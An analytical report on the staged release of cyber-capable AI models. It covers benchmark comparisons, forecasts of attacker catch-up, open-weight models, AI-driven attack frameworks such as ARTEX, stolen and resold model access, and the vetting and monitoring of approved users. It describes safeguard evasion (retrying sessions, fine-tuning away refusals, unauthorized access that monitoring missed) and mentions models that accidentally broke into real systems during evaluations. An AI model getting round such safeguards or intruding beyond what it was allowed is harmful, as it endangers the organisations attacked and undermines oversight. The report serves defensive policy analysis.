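### GPT-5.5-Cyber and the public GPT-5.5

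OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than the public GPT-5.5. The case for limiting the Cyber version therefore depends on how well the public model's safeguards work, not on a large gap in skill.

The bigger improvement in OpenAI's range was from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which scored 19 percentage points higher on AISI's hardest puzzles. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards, about two weeks after Anthropic had decided that its own safeguards were not ready for a model at this level. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview performed so similarly on the puzzles and the first network test that one of these decisions looks hard to defend. Anthropic's caution is easier to understand in light of the later exploit tests, where Mythos Preview was well ahead in the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

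### The April claims and the models of late 2026

Anthropic's claim of a leap in writing exploits held up in tests that outsiders designed, but a leap in finding flaws remains unproven. Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws than earlier models, and certainly more convenient, but those models were already good at it. The June letter was therefore right about code review but too dismissive about exploits.

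By June, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. On a benchmark of complete attacks that Epoch AI cites, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Since Fable 5 gave the public the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Anthropic was now mostly restricting permissions, as OpenAI had done in April. Later that month, OpenAI moved toward restricting the model itself with its more capable Cyber model.

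By October Anthropic's list of its most capable models included Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and vetted security professionals could apply to use them with fewer safeguards. Anthropic included no security scores for these models in its announcement. AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. If progress since April has only matched the February rate, the best models in December can handle tasks about three times as long as Mythos Preview could. AISI could not confirm this with its older tests, because Mythos Preview solved all six of their longest tasks every time. AISI is building harder tests that include active defenders.

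## How soon attackers would have the same capability anyway

Mythos Preview's lead in April, whatever its size, protected defenders only until attackers could use a similar model. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected that to happen soon.

### The forecasts

OpenAI wrote in its April plan that advanced cyber-capable AI would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, but it gave no date. It left open whether democracies could first turn a "temporary capability lead" into a lasting advantage. It did not say how skilled a model had to be to count, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. OpenAI also asked governments to help validate the risk that competitors in hostile countries would follow quickly, which suggests that it was less sure of the pace.

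Anthropic's forecast is easier to check. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, the company expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Counted from the publication date, that is between December 2, 2026 and June 2, 2027. Anthropic added that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

### One expectation, two conclusions

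Anthropic concluded that defenders should patch the most important software first. If defenders have only a few weeks before attackers have the same capability, a newcomer may spend most of that time on contracts and set-up. A company that maintains a browser or an operating system can use the time to make patches that will still protect people after attackers catch up.

OpenAI concluded that as many defenders as possible should have the models before attackers catch up. An organisation that waits until then to learn to use them will be too late.

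So Anthropic was mainly concerned with what defenders could repair before attackers caught up, while OpenAI was mainly concerned with who could cope afterwards. If attackers are only weeks behind, Anthropic's choice of partners makes more sense, because nobody can enrol thousands of organisations in three weeks. But withholding the model then prevents little harm. By June, Anthropic had accepted much of OpenAI's point, writing that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It still wanted stronger safeguards before offering them that widely.

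### When comparable models appeared

The date when attackers would have the same capability depends on the test, because a model can be comparable to Mythos Preview at simulated attacks but not at writing exploits, and its public version may refuse to do either.

AISI published its GPT-5.5 results on April 30, and Willison noted the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. By July GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's code engine, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The best comparisons for open-weight models are two government evaluations, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026).

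| Date in 2026 | Model | Head start from April 7 | Test and result | Like for like with Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 30 | GPT-5.5, the first rival closed model and the first on general release | 3 weeks | AISI's puzzles and company network: about equal | Partly. Same tasks, but an early copy of Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own public model | 9 weeks | Complete attacks: its twin, Mythos 5, scored higher | No. The public version has strong safeguards |
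| June 16 | GLM-5.2, open-weight | Not yet comparable at 10 weeks | CAISI's ExploitBench run: 21.4% against 57.2% | Yes |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6, closed | 13 weeks | ExploitBench: higher | Uncertain. Scores depend on the set-up |
| By November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | 30 weeks | AISI's three new simulated networks: about equal to Mythos 5 | No. The comparison is with a later Anthropic model |

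The three-week figure is the weakest. AISI later found that a newer copy of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated networks. CAISI ran both models on two other tests with the filters around them switched off. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a small difference given the margins of error. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. OpenAI had therefore caught up within weeks at solving puzzles, but not at exploiting flaws.

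The entry for GPT-5.6 also needs caution because two published scores may not measure the same thing. ExploitBench's developers counted the flaws a model exploited to run code of its choice, while CAISI gave credit for each step towards that.

### Open-weight models through the summer

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was already good at finding some flaws. Semgrep tested it on a common fault in which a website fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, against 37% for the best Claude set-up. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found. But Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media UK that Mythos's real strength was generating exploits and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

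CAISI's scores supported Dennison's claim. They also showed that GLM-5.2's refusals would do little to hinder an attacker. The model declined most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an exploit. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it to stop refusing.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate came from comparing GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On short tasks GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the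 jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

An attacker may care as much about price. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker could make more than twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 on the same budget.

The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The British and American testing bodies examined it together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%. In August, however, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack. Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network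 four months earlier. If completing a simulated network attack is enough to count as the same capability, which is a looser definition, the head start over open-weight models was closer to four months than seven.

Downloading such a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A criminal would have to rent specialised servers or find a company willing to host the model.

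### The autumn models

The Chinese developer Z.ai initially held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It later released them. By October, GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on Epoch AI's security index. Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that closed models had reached the same level 6 to 7 months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap in 2026 at only four months.

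GLM-5.3 could also write exploits. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that these required only one click from the victim. Dennison's verdict had therefore become doubtful within about three months, at least for flaws that the model can locate from a published fix. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is harder.

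Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23 and whose weights became public on November 4. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. It then measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

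| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the attack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19% in the released version, but it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of the skill evidently came from elsewhere. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more of the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks, across hundreds of fields. This fits Carlini and colleagues' explanation that Mythos Preview's exploit skills came with general progress in coding and reasoning. If they are right, developers cannot keep attack skills out of a strong coding model simply by leaving texts about attacks out of its training.

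The removal also probably didn't deny attackers much. They could download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test, and anyone with enough computing power could train Kimi K3.1 Pro further on attack material. Moonshot's decision still has some value as an example for other developers, because the company accepted a lower score to reduce misuse.

Moonshot said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind the best closed models, and AISI's tests support this. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5 from June on simulated networks with stronger protection than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, in every completed run, OpenAI's newest models had solved a network with no deliberately planted way in. So open-weight models had reached the level of danger seen in the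 spring, but they still trailed the newest closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter delay on December 3. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model.

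His figures are a poor guide to the Glasswing head start because they come from an index of general ability, not security skill, and leave out withheld models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

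### What defenders could do with the time

The length of the head start depends on what counts as a comparable model. It was 3 weeks if the model has to match Mythos Preview at puzzles and simulated attacks, 13 weeks if it has to match Mythos Preview at exploits, and at most 30 weeks if it must also be free of its developer's control. Many Glasswing partners had a few more weeks.

The length of the defenders' head start depends largely on OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 shorten it only for attackers who can get past the refusals and filters or pass as defenders. If the safeguards stopped nearly all attackers, the head start lasted until the autumn.

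Three weeks is enough to search a good deal of code. The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the eight weeks to June 2, according to Anthropic, which at a steady rate means about 4,000 in the first three weeks. Repairs take longer. Anthropic allowed up to 135 days (19 weeks) between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so when GPT-5.6 came out, a maintainer could still have been working on a flaw reported on April 7. That period would have ended 11 weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared, and users could have installed the patch in that time.

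Even 30 weeks does little for equipment that somebody has to visit, such as the Saflok hotel locks.

Thirty weeks would also have been enough to equip many more defenders, but both companies reached the weaker ones late. Anthropic's second group, about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare, could join only from June 2, which left them at most 22 weeks. OpenAI promised in April to reach small utilities and local governments. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. That was between five and nine weeks before Moonshot published the weights. Axios noted that many of these organisations also needed more staff who understood the physical systems they were protecting.

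Anthropic's June forecast has held up well so far, and was perhaps slightly too cautious. An open-weight model at roughly this level appeared four weeks before the forecast window opened. It isn't yet clear whether "many" companies will have such a model by June 2027, but OpenAI and Moonshot already do, and DeepSeek may.

### Spread, distillation and theft

All these dates apply only if competitors develop the capability themselves. A thief who copied Mythos Preview's files would have had the whole model immediately, without Anthropic's filters or monitoring, and the head start would have ended that day. Trends in test scores can't predict such a theft. Broader access would not necessarily make it much more likely, because participants send requests to a model on someone else's servers and never receive the files. Employees and intruders at the companies that hold the files are a greater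 risk, which is why OpenAI's plan dealt with insiders separately from users.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, falls between the two. The thief needs only accounts, but gets an imperfect copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers to improve Kimi K3.

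Neither accusation is proven, and the timing makes the second one somewhat puzzling. Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference on July 17, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three weeks in total. Still, distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker than the American models at exploits. Fable 5's safeguards blocked much security work, so its answers would have contained few exploits to learn from.

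If distillation speeds up competitors, Anthropic has another reason to start with a small release. Anyone with an account could collect answers from GPT-5.5, but outsiders would have needed a partner's access to collect them from Mythos Preview. But Moonshot says the improvement from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro came from its own training, which withholding an American model would not have prevented.

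## Whether attackers are outpacing defenders

A head start helps defenders only if they can act before it ends. OpenAI argued in April that defenders had to hurry because attackers were already using AI. Security companies' figures show that attackers moved very fast in 2025, but mostly for reasons other than AI. Since September 2026, AI has clearly played a part in many attacks, though most of these attacks exploited old weaknesses that defenders could have fixed without a new model.

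### OpenAI's "limited window"

OpenAI wrote at the end of its action plan that "we have a limited window of time to get it right". Help Net Security's headline was "Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says", which suggests that defenders have less and less time to respond to an attack. The window in the plan is longer and vaguer, because it lasts as long as the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI.

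The headline has some basis, because OpenAI also wrote that the "threat environment is accelerating". In support, it cited types of incident such as large-scale ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and attacks on software suppliers. It did not name any cases, explain AI's role in them, or give any measurement of how long defenders have to respond.

Security companies do measure this, using three intervals:

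- Time to exploit runs from the day a vulnerability or its patch becomes public to the first known attack that uses it.
- Time to patch runs from the same day until an organisation has installed the fix.
- Breakout time runs from an intruder's first access to one machine until the intruder reaches another.

An organisation is exposed when it takes longer to patch a flaw than attackers take to exploit it. If attackers do get in, breakout time is roughly how long the organisation has to contain the damage. Companies measure these times from slightly different starting points and study different victims, so subtracting one company's figure from another's would be misleading.

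### Exploits that arrive before the patch

Google's threat researchers put the mean time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, -1 day in 2024 and an estimated -7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

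Prompt patching can still protect against most flaws when the mean is -7 days, because a few extreme cases can pull the mean down. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is -7 days, but an organisation that always patches within four days is safe from nine of the ten. The median, the middle value when the cases are sorted, is five days and describes that organisation's position much better.

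Real figures can differ this much too. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long flaws took to reach the US agency CISA's public list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean was higher because some flaws took much longer than the rest. Rapid7 interpreted the declines as acceleration. *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, instead describes the speed of exploitation as consistently high from year to year, including in 2025.

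Time to exploit also reflects only the first attack anywhere in the world, which may not be the one a particular organisation faces. At least two groups exploited a vulnerability in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards, Help Net Security reported. An organisation that patched immediately would have kept out the later three, which is one reason to patch quickly even when time to exploit is negative. Stopping the first two would have required someone on the defending side to find the flaw earlier.

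### Slower patching and faster intruders

Defenders took longer to patch in 2025. The 2026 edition of an annual study by Verizon, the American telecoms company, covers more than 22,000 data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The organisations it surveyed had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The time needed for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The Center calls these figures means, but Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes the same 11-day increase as a change in the median. A heavier workload may be part of the reason, since the median organisation had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to fix than a year earlier.

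Verizon also found that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches. Stolen credentials had led in every earlier edition, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In Mandiant's investigations, however, exploits had led for six years in a row, and their share in 2025 was almost the same, at 32%. Verizon's researchers attributed the change in their findings more to difficulty keeping up with patches than to AI, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports, though they expected new models to make matters worse.

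Once inside, criminals spread faster than before. CrowdStrike (2026) found that their average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. It reported that the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. Mandiant instead measured how long one criminal group took after breaking in to hand its access to another group, which might then install ransomware.

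| What was measured | Before | 2025 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch release to first exploitation, mean | -1 day (2024) | -7 days, estimated | Google |
| Time to fix a vulnerability fully | 32 days (a year earlier) | 43 days | Verizon |
| Criminals' breakout time, average | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Break-in to transfer to a second group, median | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
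| Break-in to detection, median | 11 days (a year earlier) | 14 days | Mandiant |

According to Kutscher, the handover takes only 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, which leaves hardly anything to hand over. The short time is therefore not necessarily a sign of automation. The time to detection, which has grown longer, combines espionage and criminal cases. Spies try to stay unnoticed, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days, so a year with more spying can raise the overall figure even if defenders get no worse at catching criminals.

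Mandiant found attackers using AI in 2025. One credential-stealing program checked infected machines for AI tools and used any it found to search for configuration files. But Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks involving AI in 2025 than in 2024. That is compatible with Mandiant's view, because an attacker who polishes a phishing message with a chatbot counts as using AI but does not necessarily move through a network any faster.

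Defenders were already losing ground on several of these measures when OpenAI published its warning in April, and AI had probably contributed little to that.

### The rise since September 2026

On September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found.

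Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by three NCSC staff, announced that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Perhaps the agency recognised the rise only after victims reported the attacks. Press accounts of the post give no count of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether "marked" means 20% more or five times as many.

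The attackers were using what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". A person gives the software a goal, and a language model splits it into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to try next, often against many targets at once. Developers built these frameworks for red teams, the specialists who attack an organisation with its permission to test it. The NCSC found that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

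The most common framework was ARTEX, which appeared as free software in July. Attackers were misusing it by August. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8, but people already had copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that a search of internet records found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages between June 1 and November 24, and that 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and red teams, so the total is not a count of attackers.

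Three investigations establish that attackers used AI, and describe how:

- Microsoft reported on October 21 that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise. Its AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to powerful administrative access in under three hours.
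- CrowdStrike tied ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, another group based in China. It targeted over 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty.
- Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacker chose the target and told the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it pass commands to the organisation's database.

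US agencies have confirmed that such attacks are widespread but have published little detail. CISA said at the start of December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but it did not separate failed attempts from break-ins. The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting organisations worldwide since at least October, but it did not name victims or the groups responsible, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). These statements are good evidence that attackers use AI, but not of how much damage it has added.

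Reports of a general rise in breaches are weaker evidence about AI. Reuters surveyed 16 security companies, which reported 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier. According to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, some were turning away victims because they had no staff free. The companies blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find, though not everyone in the industry agreed. The companies can count their own cases but can't tell from the count what caused the rise, and a company that sells protection has some interest in giving an alarming answer. The sample is also small, and a firm may get more calls because its competitors are full.

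### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit

In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not grow as fast as the number recorded. The two should have grown at about the same rate if AI were letting attackers exploit every new flaw that defenders found.

In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation between January and June. That count equals 1.4% of the number of vulnerabilities published in those months, so about 35,000 were published. At the previous year's 1.9%, the count would have been about 670.

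VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, so the 495 are an increase of about 12%. At the 2025 share of 1.9%, 442 exploited flaws correspond to roughly 23,000 published ones, so the number published grew by about half. Even if the number of recorded flaws had doubled, a fall in the exploited share from 1.9% to 1.4% would mean about 47% more exploited flaws, not twice as many.

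VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI tools. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. So far, attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws found with AI tools.

This is reassuring about the spring but is weak evidence about the autumn, for two reasons besides the dates. First, VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one organisation or ten thousand. CISA said that attackers with AI frameworks were going after the same vulnerabilities as before, only faster and at more organisations, and attacks could multiply in that way without raising VulnCheck's count. Second, the share compares newly exploited flaws with newly published ones, although many of the exploited flaws are older. Only 422 of the flaws published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year, according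 to CyberScoop, so more than half of the 884 were published earlier.

### Wider access or better patching

OpenAI's premise that criminals can do real harm with ordinary models has held up well. By November CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that delegated decisions to AI, some of which used older open models. "The safeguards are easy to overcome," Loui said. If one attempt to get past them failed, an attacker could start a new session and try again.

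Most defenders do not necessarily need a permissive model. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs. Such weaknesses might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find them in minutes. An organisation can remove a forgotten key without a model that writes exploits. Stronger models also use simple methods. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally got into real systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

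The frameworks' agents also try every possible entrance, which leaves traces that ordinary monitoring can pick up, so a defender with modest tools has a fair chance of noticing them. The NCSC warned that this might not last if developers of future frameworks prioritized stealth.

Speed is the better argument for giving defenders more AI. On December 1 the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The organisations in Verizon's survey were taking 43 days. Administrators are unlikely to close that gap just by working faster, but AI could help them decide which patches are urgent and test whether an update breaks anything. Most of this work does not involve attacking a system, so public models or OpenAI's middle level of access would usually be enough. Taking unneeded systems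 off the internet requires no AI and protects them even from zero-days.

Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI went further and recommended containing AI-driven attacks automatically. That makes sense if an intruder can reach a second machine in 29 minutes, before anyone has read the alert. A simple rule can already cut off an account that behaves strangely. Giving a language model that power is riskier, because a hospital could lose access to its records over a false alarm. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers autonomous AI defences too immature to rely on, so he expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. Wider access to models would not immediately remove this disadvantage.

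OpenAI's case is most convincing when the defenders are security companies. If some of them are turning victims away, a model that readily studies malware and reconstructs an attack could let the same staff handle more cases. But security companies are far fewer than the thousands OpenAI wanted to admit. Anthropic's choice of software makers as early partners also looks sound for zero-days.

Faster patching and fewer exposed systems would probably have protected more organisations from the attacks of autumn 2026 than permissive models would. This could change quite soon. The NCSC gave its December advice after OpenAI's newest models had solved the AISI test network that had no planted way in. If attackers get models that can do this against real networks, fixing known weaknesses will stop a smaller share of attacks, and defenders will have a much stronger case for getting the same models.

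## Whether vetting and monitoring keep attackers out

Stronger models help defenders less if attackers can use them too. To keep attackers out, OpenAI and Anthropic both need honest approved users, secure accounts and quick detection of misuse. Anthropic has to trust fewer people, but in April each of them could use a model that nobody outside its programme had. For models on general release, safeguards matter more than vetting, because an attacker who can bypass the safeguards on an ordinary account has no reason to apply for approval.

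### Honest users

An identity check ties an account to a person, so OpenAI can ban the person, not just an email address. A criminal who depends on anonymity has good reason to stay away. But the check can't show what the person intends, and a spy agency can presumably supply an employee with convincing identity documents.

A record of legitimate security work does not prove honesty either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One of them claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. An applicant like that could show OpenAI genuine payments for finding flaws, which are about the best reference a freelance researcher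 can offer.

Anthropic had less reason to worry that its partners were fronts for criminals, because it chose well-known organisations such as Apple. But a reputable organisation can still give a login to a dishonest employee or contractor. Anthropic monitored its partners' requests but blocked none of them, so such a person would have had full use of Mythos Preview until somebody noticed.

No misuse of a TAC account seems to have become public. OpenAI mentioned none when it described the programme in May, but it also didn't say how many applicants it had turned away or how many accounts it had closed. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because a careful criminal would look much like a legitimate customer.

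### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview, but outsiders got in on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a small group had been using the model since April 7. The members gathered information about unreleased AI models in a private channel on the chat service Discord, according to The Next Web. One of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group guessed the model's online address from what it knew of Anthropic's usual practices. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that helps to train AI models, Fortune (2026) reported.

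The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. It reportedly still had access when the story appeared, two weeks after getting in. Bloomberg's source said the members had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems, and said it had no indication that the activity went beyond those systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that the company had not confirmed how widely or how long the outsiders used the model, or whether they found any vulnerabilities. The evidence that they did no harm therefore comes mostly from one anonymous person.

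The group got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Keeping Glasswing small would not have prevented this, because a developer has suppliers however few customers it approves. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg, even though it was monitoring the model's use. If so, its monitoring missed the group for two weeks. Perhaps the monitoring was designed to detect attacks and the group's requests were harmless, but unapproved users should have been easier to detect than attacks.

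### Stolen and resold access

OpenAI's rules on phishing-resistant sign-in protect the login, but programs usually reach a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody cancels it. In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers stole their victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. Anthropic says they used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

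Criminals also buy access. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that underground sellers were offering models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97% (龙, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*). At that discount, the most expensive ChatGPT or Claude subscription, at $200 a month, would cost $6. Some sellers promise a new account if the AI company bans the first one. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes hackers who sold unlimited use of AI for $60 and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That bill would pay for almost 50 searches like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on OpenBSD. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes another network, which illegally sells access to leading American models in China.

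These reports concern AI accounts in general and do not show that anyone was selling TAC or Glasswing access. The sellers' guarantee supports the case for vetting, because a seller can easily replace a banned ordinary account, but replacing a vetted one requires another person who has passed the checks or another approved organisation to steal access from.

### The chance of at least one failure

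The more organisations a programme approves, the more likely it is that at least one will lose control of its access. Suppose each has the same chance, *p*, of losing control during a year, and that one organisation's failure does not affect another's. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table uses two invented values of *p*. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and had about 200 by June. For OpenAI's "thousands", the table uses 3,000.

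| Approved organisations | At least one failure, if *p* is 0.1% | At least one failure, if *p* is 1% | Expected failures a year, if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 30 |

If each organisation has a 1% risk of failure per year, a programme of 50 has a 39% chance of at least one failure in a year, and a programme of 3,000 is almost certain to have one. To match the small programme's 39%, each of the 3,000 would need a yearly risk of about 0.017%, roughly one-sixtieth as high. The small programme's advantage also shrinks as it grows. With 200 organisations at the same 1% risk, Glasswing would be more likely than not to have a failure within a year.

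These assumptions probably make the small programme look safer than it is. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft each count as one participant in this calculation, but each might give dozens of employees access. If each of the 50 organisations enrolled 60 people, Glasswing would also have 3,000 users, any of whom could lose a key or misuse the model. Many of OpenAI's participants are individuals, so approving one of them adds only one user.

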